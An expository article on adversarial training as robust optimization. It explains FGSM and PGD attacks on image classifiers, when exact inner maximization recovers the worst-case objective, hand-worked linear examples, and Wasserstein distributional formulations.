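# Adversarial training as robust optimization: when the attack solves the worst-case problem exactly, and what gradient attacks leave open

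## The worst-case objective and the training procedure

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often a neural network that classifies images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters on the original training examples, whereas adversarial training first alters each example to raise the model's error as far as possible, or nearly so, and then adjusts the parameters on the altered copy. The method is an attempt to solve a problem from robust optimization, which looks for decisions that remain good when the data are wrong within known limits.

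Adversarial training addresses a weakness found in otherwise accurate networks, which misclassify some inputs that lie very close to correctly classified ones. These inputs are called adversarial examples. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) describe how Szegedy and colleagues produced the first ones. They took an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label $y'$, and searched for the change $\Delta$ that minimized $c\|\Delta\|_2 + \ell(\theta; x+\Delta, y')$ while keeping every pixel in range. Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction departs from the given label. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the prediction towards the wrong label. The resulting changes were barely visible to people.

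Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that requires only a linear score $w^\top x$. If every entry of $x$ changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score increases by $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. With thousands of pixels, this increase can be large even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Before anyone can ask whether a model resists such changes, somebody has to fix which changes count. The perturbation set $S$ is the collection of changes that the adversary may make to an input, and the usual choice is a norm ball,

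$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

which lets every pixel move by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and $\epsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the CIFAR-10 adversary may shift each colour value by eight levels. The ball is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and a rough one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who work with it throughout, leave better notions of similarity to future research. Any statement about a model's robustness holds relative to the set.

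Robust optimization dealt with this kind of uncertain data long before it was applied to neural networks. In a linear programme, a planner chooses $x$ to minimize $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$. If, because of measurement error, the planner knows only that $(A,b,c)$ lies in some uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a cautious choice is the $x$ that satisfies the constraints for every member of $\mathcal{U}$ and has the lowest worst-case value of $c^\top x$. Optimization researchers call this worst-case problem the robust counterpart of the original. Some papers, such as *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021), reserve the name for a reformulation that ordinary solvers can handle.

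Sometimes such a reformulation is easy to find. Shaham and colleagues mention a least-squares problem in which an adversary may add to the data matrix $A$ any matrix $\Delta$ of Frobenius norm at most $\gamma$ (the root of the sum of its squared entries):

$$\min_x \max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \gamma} \|(A+\Delta)x - b\|_2 \;=\; \min_x \; \|Ax-b\|_2 + \gamma\|x\|_2 .$$

By the triangle inequality, the adversary can add at most $\gamma\|x\|_2$ to the error, and it can reach this bound with a $\Delta$ that lengthens the error vector without changing its direction. The maximum therefore has a formula, which replaces the maximization with a familiar penalty on large coefficients. Most of the difficulties of adversarial training arise because no such formula exists in general for neural networks.

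Ordinary training on $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ minimizes the average loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Replacing each input by its worst version within the perturbation set gives the pointwise robust counterpart,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta_i \in S} \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The maximum inside the sum is the robust loss of input $i$. Finding it for fixed $\theta$ is the inner problem, and choosing $\theta$ to minimize the average robust loss is the outer problem. Mądry and colleagues write the same objective with an expectation over the data distribution in place of the average over a sample. They also point out that if the robust loss of an input is small enough, no allowed perturbation of that input can fool the network, whatever method the adversary uses to look for one.

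"Pointwise" refers to the index on $\delta_i$, which means that every input has its own worst perturbation. By contrast, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, give an example of adversarial training in which a single perturbation applies to all inputs. That adversary is weaker than one that can perturb each input separately. For example, if the loss is $\delta$ on one input and $-\delta$ on another, with $|\delta| \le \epsilon$, the average loss under a shared perturbation is always zero, while separate perturbations can raise it to $\epsilon$.

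Because each example has its own perturbation, the inner problem splits into $n$ independent searches. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that one can equivalently write the objective as a single maximization over all the perturbations $(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$. This gives it the general form $\min_\theta \max_\delta f(\theta, \delta)$, called a min-max or saddle-point problem.

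### The training loop

Stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moving the parameters a little way against it. Adversarial training runs an attack at the start of each iteration. With a learning rate $\eta$, the loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch $B$ of training examples.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed. For every $i$ in $B$, run an attack that returns a perturbation $\hat\delta_i \in S$ with a high loss $\ell(\theta; x_i + \hat\delta_i, y_i)$.
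3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the parameter gradient at the attacked inputs, $g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i + \hat\delta_i, y_i)$.
4. Update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$ and return to step 1.

Step 3 computes the gradient with the attack's answer held fixed, even though changing $\theta$ would also change that answer. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the derivative of a maximum, justifies this when the attack has found a true maximizer and certain conditions hold.

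Shaham and colleagues published this loop with an attack of one gradient step per input. Each update then takes two forward-backward passes through the network, one to build the perturbation and one to update the parameters, so they expected training to take about twice as long as usual. With a ten-step attack, each update takes eleven passes. Shaham and colleagues updated the parameters using only the perturbed inputs, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had minimized a weighted sum of the loss on the original input and the loss on the perturbed one.

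### FGSM and PGD

The training loop does not specify how the attack works. An exact attack would return a global maximizer of the inner problem. In practice, people mostly use gradient attacks, which increase the loss by following its gradient with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes this gradient as efficiently as it computes the gradient with respect to the parameters.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It rests on a linear approximation of the loss around the original input,

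$$\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) \approx \ell(\theta; x, y) + \langle \nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y), \delta \rangle .$$

The right-hand side is easy to maximize over the $\ell_\infty$ ball, because each coordinate of $\delta$ contributes separately and does best at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, whichever matches the sign of the gradient there. The attacked input is therefore

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

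Under the same approximation, the best step in an $\ell_2$ ball points along the gradient, and the best step in an $\ell_1$ ball changes only the pixel or few pixels where the gradient is largest.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea with shorter steps and a fresh gradient each time. The name comes from viewing it as descent on the negative loss; on the loss itself it is an ascent. From a starting point $x^0$ in the ball around $x$, it computes

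$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ denotes projection, which sends a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, projection clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves between gradient computations. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps, and further steps can help only by reversing some pixels as the gradient changes. A large $\alpha$ crosses the ball in fewer steps than a small one, but it follows the loss surface less closely and may jump over a maximum.

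Mądry and colleagues start PGD at random points of the ball. Random restarts repeat the whole attack from several such points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. To see why this can help, suppose the perturbation $\delta$ is a single number between $-1$ and $2$, and the loss is $\delta^2$. Gradient ascent from zero does not move, because the slope there is zero. From $-0.5$ it moves to $-1$, where the loss is 1, and from $0.5$ it moves to $2$, where the loss is 4. A uniformly random start falls below zero one time in three, so ten random starts would all miss the maximum about once in 59,000 attempts. For an image with thousands of pixels, nobody can calculate this probability in advance, because nobody knows what fraction of starting points lead to the maximum.

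Every perturbation that a gradient attack returns is in $S$, so its loss cannot exceed the robust loss. The suboptimality gap is the robust loss minus the loss that the attack reached. In the toy example, this gap is 3 for the run that ends at $-1$.

### Concavity and the classes of min-max problem

A function $h$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, that is, if $h(tu + (1-t)v) \le t\,h(u) + (1-t)\,h(v)$ for all $u$, $v$ and all $t$ between 0 and 1. It is concave if the inequality runs the other way. A stationary point is one at which first-order information shows no direction of improvement. For a maximum over $S$ the condition at $\delta^*$ reads

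$$\langle \nabla h(\delta^*), \delta - \delta^* \rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for all } \delta \in S .$$

If $h$ is concave and $S$ convex, every stationary point is a global maximum. Without concavity, a stationary point need not be a global maximum. In the toy example above, $-1$, $0$ and $2$ are all stationary, and $0$ is the minimum. This matters for PGD because *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the general guarantee for projected gradient methods on smooth functions as convergence to first-order stationary points.

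Optimization researchers classify min-max problems by whether $f(\theta, \delta)$ is convex in the minimizing variables $\theta$ and concave in the maximizing variables $\delta$. Convex-concave problems have both properties, and their theory dates back to von Neumann in 1928. Nonconvex-concave problems are concave in $\delta$ but not convex in $\theta$, so the inner problem remains manageable. Nonconvex-nonconcave problems have neither property. They are still called saddle-point problems, but Luo and colleagues note that the classical minimax theorems fail for them and that a saddle point (a pair $(\theta, \delta)$ where changing only $\theta$ cannot lower $f$ and changing only $\delta$ cannot raise it) need not exist.

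"Stationary" also has more than one meaning when there are two players. In *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, Zhang, Xu and So (2026) distinguish game stationarity, where $\theta$ and $\delta$ each satisfy a first-order condition with the other held fixed, from optimization stationarity, which concerns the worst-case value $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta f(\theta, \delta)$ as a function of $\theta$ alone. Adversarial training aims for a low $\phi$. Game stationarity ignores the order in which the players move, and Luo and colleagues warn that it may not suit a problem in which the adversary responds after the parameters are set.

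The loss of a neural network is in general not concave in the perturbation, so standard adversarial training is a nonconvex-nonconcave problem, as Mądry and colleagues (2017) and Luo and colleagues (2026) say. Robey calls the inner maximization nonconcave for most modern classes of function. Even a linear classifier can have a nonconcave loss. Its logistic loss, $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)))$ with $y = \pm 1$, is convex in $\delta$. FGSM is still exact in this case, because the loss depends on $\delta$ only through $w^\top\delta$ and always rises in the same direction. Lack of concavity therefore removes the general guarantee that an attack finds the worst case, but does not by itself show that the attack has failed.

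The label "nonconvex-concave" appears in papers on robust training, but it fits only special or modified versions of the problem. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020) describes a common modification. For each image, the method runs one targeted attack towards each of the ten labels and lets the adversary choose among the ten results instead of searching the whole ball. It then replaces that choice with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The objective is linear in the weights, hence concave, and some optimal choice puts all the weight on a single candidate, so the relaxation doesn't change the maximum over the ten candidates. However, the ball may contain a perturbation with a higher loss than any of them. Zhang and colleagues test their method on a still narrower problem, with twenty MNIST images, ten fixed candidates for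 each, and one set of weights that all the images share. They say that the experiment does not measure robustness to unrestricted perturbations.

### Where the formulation came from

Training on adversarial examples is older than the worst-case objective. Szegedy and colleagues added such examples to the training set, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked informally that the procedure looked like a min-max problem over $\ell_\infty$ balls. In 2015, Shaham and colleagues set out to make that remark rigorous. They wrote the objective as a sum of per-example maxima over uncertainty sets and derived FGSM as the solution of the linearized inner problem. They stated that finding the exact maximizer "is intractable in general", so their algorithm takes only one step.

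Mądry and colleagues gave the formulation its best-known form in 2017 and traced it back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They were more hopeful about the inner problem. Based on experiments with many random restarts, they argued that PGD solves it well enough in practice, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima could exist. The framework is still used well outside image recognition. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies the same objective and a one-step linearized attack to fine-tuning models on sentences.

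Adversarial training updates the model using the loss at the points the attack has reached, while the pointwise robust counterpart uses the loss at the worst points. The two can differ. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when PGD leaves the inner problem unsolved, but adds that the resulting networks still seem robust to the type of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that people generally stop the inner search early, and that a gradient computed at a poor maximizer can send the outer step in the wrong direction. How well adversarial training solves the worst-case problem depends on how large the suboptimality gap is during training and how much a gap of that size affects the finished model.

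## Proof that an exact attack recovers the worst-case objective

For a single training input, the claim is true by definition, because an exact attack returns the perturbation with the highest loss, and that loss is the robust loss. For $n$ inputs, the claim needs a short proof, since the min-max form maximizes over all the perturbations jointly, while the training loop attacks each input separately.

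### Separate perturbations

Fix the parameters $\theta$ and write $g_i(\delta_i) = \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$ for the loss on input $i$. The claim is that

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n \in S} \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i(\delta_i) \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta_i\in S} g_i(\delta_i).$$

The left side is at most the right, because each term $g_i(\delta_i)$ is at most its own maximum for any perturbations the adversary picks. To show that the two sides are equal, let $\delta_i^*$ maximize $g_i$ for each $i$. The choice for one input does not restrict the choice for another, so the adversary can choose the whole list $(\delta_1^*,\dots,\delta_n^*)$, which attains the right side.

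The maxima exist if the loss is continuous and $S$ is closed and bounded. Otherwise the same argument works with suprema and perturbations whose losses come arbitrarily close to them. The argument does not require concavity, and the perturbation set may differ between inputs. For example, *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) gives each training point its own radius $\epsilon_i$, which is zero for points that the adversary cannot perturb.

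The proof requires that the loss on input $i$ depend on no perturbation other than $\delta_i$. Batch normalization, a common network component that rescales internal values by their mean and variance, breaks this condition if those statistics come from the attacked batch, because changing one image then slightly alters the loss on the others. Keeping the statistics fixed during the attack restores the condition.

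Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the average robust loss. An exact attack on all $n$ inputs evaluates $\phi(\theta)$ without error, and an exact attack on a randomly drawn batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. (The gradient is a further matter and needs Danskin's theorem.)

The weaker adversary with one shared perturbation faces the added condition $\delta_1=\dots=\delta_n$. Therefore

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\frac1n\sum_i g_i(\delta)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta_i\in S} g_i(\delta_i),$$

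with equality only if some single $\delta$ is a worst case for every input. Exactly solving the shared problem gives a lower bound on $\phi(\theta)$, and the bound can be loose.

### An attack that falls short by at most η

Now let the attack be imperfect. Write $\phi_A(\theta)$ for the average loss that it reaches, and suppose that its suboptimality gap is at most $\eta$ on every input and at every $\theta$. Then

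$$\phi(\theta)-\eta\;\le\;\phi_A(\theta)\;\le\;\phi(\theta)\qquad\text{for all }\theta .$$

Let $\theta_A$ be a global minimizer of the attacked loss $\phi_A$, and $\theta^*$ a global minimizer of the robust objective $\phi$. Then

$$\phi(\theta_A)\;\le\;\phi_A(\theta_A)+\eta\;\le\;\phi_A(\theta^*)+\eta\;\le\;\phi(\theta^*)+\eta .$$

The first step uses the gap, the second holds because $\theta_A$ minimizes $\phi_A$, and the third holds because the attacked loss never exceeds the true maximum. The model trained on the attacked loss therefore has a robust loss within $\eta$ of the best achievable. When $\eta=0$, the two objectives are the same function, so they have the same minimizers. If the outer optimizer stops at a point whose attacked loss is $\nu$ above the minimum, the bound becomes $\eta+\nu$.

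Both assumptions are strong. Nobody can generally certify that a network's loss has been globally minimized. The chain of inequalities uses the bound on the gap only at $\theta_A$, but we assume it everywhere because nobody knows in advance where $\theta_A$ will lie, and minimizing $\phi_A$ favours parameters at which the attack does badly. Suppose that, of a hundred candidate models, ninety-nine have robust loss 0.5 and the attack finds all of it. The last has robust loss 2, but the attack reaches only 0.1. Training picks the last model, even though the average gap over the hundred is only 0.019.

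For some problems, one can prove a uniform bound on the gap. Luo and colleagues replace the continuous set of perturbations with finitely many samples. If every allowed perturbation lies within distance $\beta$ of a sample, and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the highest loss among the samples is within $L\beta$ of the true maximum for all parameters. For smooth losses, they improve this to a bound proportional to $\beta^2$ by adding a gradient-based correction to the loss at each sample. The bound on the optimal value then follows much as above. For images, this method needs too many samples. Guaranteeing a sample within $\epsilon/2$ of every point in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, with distances also measured in that norm, takes at least $2^d$ samples in $d$ dimensions, which is about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

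A small error in the objective can also allow a larger error in the parameters. Luo and colleagues relate the two with a growth function, the least amount by which the worst-case value exceeds its minimum at distance $\tau$ or more from the minimizers. If this function is $\tau^2$, an excess loss of 0.01 keeps the parameters within 0.1 of a minimizer, but if it is $\tau^4$, they can be about 0.32 away.

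### A linear classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, and its margin on a labelled point is $m=y\,w^\top x$, with $y=\pm1$. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ falls as the margin rises, so the adversary should lower the margin as far as it can. The largest possible reduction is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} -y\,w^\top\delta=\epsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w^\top u ,$$

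where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of $w$. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The robust loss is therefore $\log(1+e^{-m+\epsilon\|w\|_*})$, and no search remains.

Take $w=(2,-1)$, an $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon=0.25$, and two training points, $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. Their margins are 1 and 2, and their mean loss is 0.220. Since $\|w\|_1=3$, the adversary can reduce each margin by up to $0.75$, which leaves 0.25 and 1.25. The losses become 0.576 and 0.252, so the mean robust loss is about 0.414. FGSM finds the worst perturbation of each point in one step, $(-0.25,0.25)$ for the first and $(0.25,-0.25)$ for the second.

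These perturbations are opposites, because for a linear classifier the worst direction depends on the input only through its label. A single shared perturbation can therefore reduce the margin of only one of the two points. If the adversary applies $(-0.25,0.25)$ to both, the margins become 0.25 and 2.75, and the mean loss is 0.319. Applying $(0.25,-0.25)$ to both gives 0.206, which is below the loss without any attack. The mean loss depends on the shared perturbation only through $w^\top\delta$ and is convex in it, so its maximum lies at one of these two extremes, and the most a shared perturbation can achieve is 0.319.

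The formula solves this inner maximization exactly, even though the loss is convex in $\delta$ rather than concave. A convex function on a box attains its maximum at a corner, but a box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, and in general a solver may have to compare a great many of them. For a linear classifier, the label and the signs of the weights determine the maximizing corner, so no comparison is needed.

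Having the exact robust loss also lets one study what training on it does. Salehi and Hassibi prove this for linearly separable data, Euclidean perturbation sets and losses such as the logistic. Plain gradient descent on

$$\sum_i \ell\big(y_i\,w^\top x_i-\epsilon_i\|w\|_2\big)$$

with a small enough step size makes $\|w\|$ grow without limit, while the direction of $w$ settles. (Here $\ell$ is a function of the margin.) For almost every data set on which a robust solution exists, it approaches the direction of a "robust max-margin" classifier, the shortest $w$ that satisfies $y_i w^\top x_i\ge1+\epsilon_i\|w\|_2$ for every point. The convergence is only logarithmic in the number of steps.

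If all the radii are equal and smaller than the largest margin (measured as a distance) that a separating line can achieve, the robust max-margin classifier is a rescaled copy of the ordinary one. Gradient descent without an adversary also tends to that direction. Exact adversarial training therefore converges to the same decision boundary as ordinary training, even though it changes the objective at every $w$. The boundaries can differ when the adversary can move some points further than others.

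### Other models with exact inner solutions

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) collects several such cases. The later conference version, *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), uses some of them to derive generalization bounds. The cases below are those in which the formula for the worst perturbation gives a simple robust loss. Here $r=w^\top x-y$ is the regression error, and $R$ is the matrix of errors on the observed entries.

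| Model and loss | Limit on the perturbation | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared loss | any norm, at most $\epsilon$ | $(\lvert r\rvert+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*)^2$ |
| Linear classifier, logistic loss | any norm, at most $\epsilon$ | $\log(1+e^{-m+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*})$ |
| Linear classifier, hinge loss | any norm, at most $\epsilon$ | $\max(0,\,1-m+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*)$ |
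| Matrix completion, squared loss | Frobenius norm, at most $\epsilon$ | $(\lVert R\rVert_F+\epsilon)^2$ |
| Matrix completion, squared loss | each entry, at most $\epsilon$ | $\sum(\lvert R_{ij}\rvert+\epsilon)^2$ |

Matrix completion fills in a partly observed table, such as users' ratings of films. The two rows for matrix completion differ as separate and joint budgets do. With a limit on each entry, the problem can be solved separately for each entry, but under a Frobenius limit all the entries share one budget, which the adversary divides in proportion to the existing errors.

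An exact formula can give the worst-case loss on an input where a gradient attack fails to find it. Suppose a point has margin 1.2 under the hinge loss, and an adversary can reduce that margin by up to 0.75. The hinge loss is zero above a margin of 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at the original point. FGSM therefore leaves the point unchanged, even though the robust loss is 1 − (1.2 − 0.75) = 0.55.

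Other cases need a small computation. For Gaussian graphical models, which are used to estimate which variables are directly related, the adversary maximizes a convex quadratic function. Under a Euclidean limit, Maurya and colleagues reduce this to a search over a single number. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, they give a semidefinite programme, a convex problem over matrices, and present its answer as the solution. But the programme omits the condition that the matrix have rank one, so the matrix may not correspond to any actual perturbation, and in general the answer is only an upper bound on the maximum.

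Their treatment of two-layer networks is the most ambitious claim, and I would not count it among the exact cases.

The method is difference-of-convex programming, which writes the function to be minimized as $g-h$, with both $g$ and $h$ convex. At each step, it replaces $h$ with its tangent at the current point and minimizes the resulting convex function. Maurya and colleagues cite proofs that the method is "globally convergent" and conclude that it finds the optimal perturbation. In that literature, the phrase usually means that the method converges from any starting point to a stationary point, which may not be the global minimum.

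A network with two hidden units shows the difference. Let its score be $-\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=-|z|$, where $z=x+\delta$, and take $x=0.5$, $\epsilon=1.5$ and label $+1$. The adversary can move $z$ anywhere from $-1$ to $2$, and the logistic loss reaches its maximum of 2.13 at $z=2$. The prescribed split gives $g=0$ and $h=|z|$. From any starting point below zero, the tangent of $h$ has slope $-1$, so the method moves to $z=-1$ and stays there, with a loss of 1.31.

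Maurya and colleagues also trained models with their perturbations and compared them with models trained on unperturbed and on randomly perturbed data. For logistic regression on ImageNet word-count features, with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, accuracy was 56.8% with the computed perturbations, 49.8% with none and 48.1% with random ones. They did not include a gradient attack in the comparison, but one would have added little for logistic regression in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because FGSM returns the same perturbation as the formula.

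### From a training sample to a data distribution

When an expectation over the data distribution $P$ replaces the average over $n$ examples, the adversary's list of perturbations becomes a rule $T$ that assigns a perturbation to every possible labelled input, and the identity to prove is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]=\sup_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;x+T(x,y),y)\big].$$

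One direction is as easy as before, since no rule can give a loss above the supremum at any input. The other direction requires a rule whose loss is close to the supremum at almost every input and which is measurable, meaning regular enough for its expected loss to exist.

The left side may not be well defined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that the worst-case loss is a supremum over uncountably many functions, so it may be non-measurable even if each function is measurable. This problem doesn't arise for a network with a continuous loss and a norm ball, because perturbations with rational coordinates approach the supremum, and a supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, jumps at the decision boundary, so this argument may not apply. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* handles such losses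 using upper semi-analytic functions, a wider class whose expectations are still well defined. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) assumes bounded losses that are upper semi-continuous, which means that they may jump up at a point but not down, and proves that the adversarial risk is then well defined.

A third way to write the same quantity lets the adversary choose a new distribution $Q$. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a plan for turning one into the other, a joint distribution over pairs of original and moved points. The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most $\epsilon$ if some coupling moves no point further than $\epsilon$, apart from a set of probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes the ball of such distributions informally as everything obtainable by perturbing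 each point by at most $\epsilon$. If the adversary may not change labels, then

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The argument is the same as in the separability proof. Every point of $Q$ comes from an original point at most $\epsilon$ away, so its loss is at most the robust loss at that original point. Moving each point to its worst position attains or approaches this bound. The adversary may also split a training point into fragments and move them to different places, but this does not increase the worst-case loss, because an average over fragments cannot exceed the maximum. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves the identity for Borel measurable functions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) presents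 it as the link between adversarial training and distributionally robust optimization, which optimizes against the worst distribution in a given set.

For binary classification in the distributional form, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses minimax theorems to exchange the learner's minimization with the adversary's maximization over $\infty$-Wasserstein balls. Those theorems assume the learner can choose any classifier. A network of fixed architecture can represent only some classifiers, so the theorems do not provide a saddle point in the parameters $\theta$.

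Robey, Chamon and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reach distributions by another route. They introduce a number $t(x,y)$ for each labelled input and minimize its expectation under the constraints

$$\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\le t(x,y)\qquad\text{for every }\delta\in S .$$

The smallest permitted $t(x,y)$ is the robust loss, so this problem is equivalent to the original. The problem is "semi-infinite" because it has one constraint for each of infinitely many perturbations. Lagrangian duality attaches a nonnegative weight to every constraint, and for each input the weights integrate to one, so they form a probability density $\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)$ over perturbations. The inner problem is then to maximize the expected loss over such densities. The expected loss is linear in $\lambda$ even if the loss itself is nonconcave in $\delta$.

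Robey and colleagues conclude that solving the robust problem does not require finding a worst-case perturbation, but this holds only in the limit. In the example of the loss $\delta^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $2$, only $\delta=2$ reaches the maximum of 4. A density spread evenly from 1.9 to 2 has an expected loss of 3.80. Narrower densities come closer to 4, but none reaches it, because every density puts some weight on perturbations with a lower loss. The supremum over densities therefore equals the maximum loss, but a sampler must still concentrate near the worst perturbations. The linear problem also has infinitely many unknowns, so $S$ must still be searched.

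### Adversaries with an average budget

The $\infty$-Wasserstein ball limits how far each point may move. For finite $p$, the $p$-Wasserstein distance instead averages the $p$-th powers of the displacements. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the root-mean-square displacement, so the adversary can move some inputs further than $\epsilon$ if it moves others less. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this threat strictly stronger than the pointwise one, because the adversary can move images near the decision boundary only slightly and use the rest of its allowance on those further away.

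In the linear example, suppose the root-mean-square displacement may be at most 0.25, with displacements still measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The best attack then moves the first point by 0.338 and the second by 0.105.

| Adversary, with $\epsilon=0.25$ | Displacements | Margins after the attack | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.220 |
| One shared perturbation | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 2.75 | 0.319 |
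| Separate perturbations | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.414 |
| Average budget ($p=2$) | 0.338 and 0.105 | −0.013 and 1.685 | 0.435 |

The pointwise adversary cannot make this classifier err on either point, but the adversary with an average budget can push the first point just across the boundary. A guarantee against all perturbations of size 0.25 therefore does not directly cover an adversary whose average displacement is 0.25.

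Bai and colleagues give a formula for how fast the worst-case loss grows with the budget when the budget is small. Under a pointwise adversary, the initial rate is the mean, over inputs, of the dual norm of the loss gradient. With $p=2$, it is the root mean square of the same norms, which is at least as large as the mean. In the example, the two rates are 0.582 and 0.624, so at $\epsilon=0.25$ the formula gives losses of 0.366 and 0.376. Both are too low because the logistic loss curves upwards.

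An average budget ties the inputs together, and the separability proof no longer applies. Duality recovers part of it. If moving a point from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x',x)$ and the average cost may be at most $\rho$, then under mild conditions the worst-case expected loss equals

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{x'}\big[\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\lambda\,c(x',x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

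For any fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, the suprema are again separate, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the result as an ordinary average loss in which each sample is replaced by its worst penalized perturbation. The inputs interact only through $\lambda$. In the linear example, the right $\lambda$ is about 2.24 per unit of squared distance, and solving each point's problem separately at that value gives the shifts in the table. Sinha and colleagues fix $\lambda$ in advance, which makes every input's problem independent but leaves the size of the budget implicit.

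In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) recover the pointwise objective from this formula. They use a truncated cost, which equals the distance for moves of at most $\epsilon$ and is infinite for longer ones, and they also set the limit on the average cost to $\epsilon$. No permitted move costs more than $\epsilon$, so the average limit never binds. For any $\lambda > 0$, the term $\lambda\epsilon$ is at least as large as the penalty on any move within the ball, so the expression is never below the average robust loss. It approaches that loss as $\lambda$ falls to zero.

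They replace the infinite cost with a steep finite one and adjust its weight during training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most damaging of their three attacks was 44.8%, compared with 42.5% for standard PGD training. Because both the objective and the attack changed, this modest gain does not show that PGD solved its inner problem badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add that distributionally robust training still overfits because its uncertainty set leaves out statistical error.

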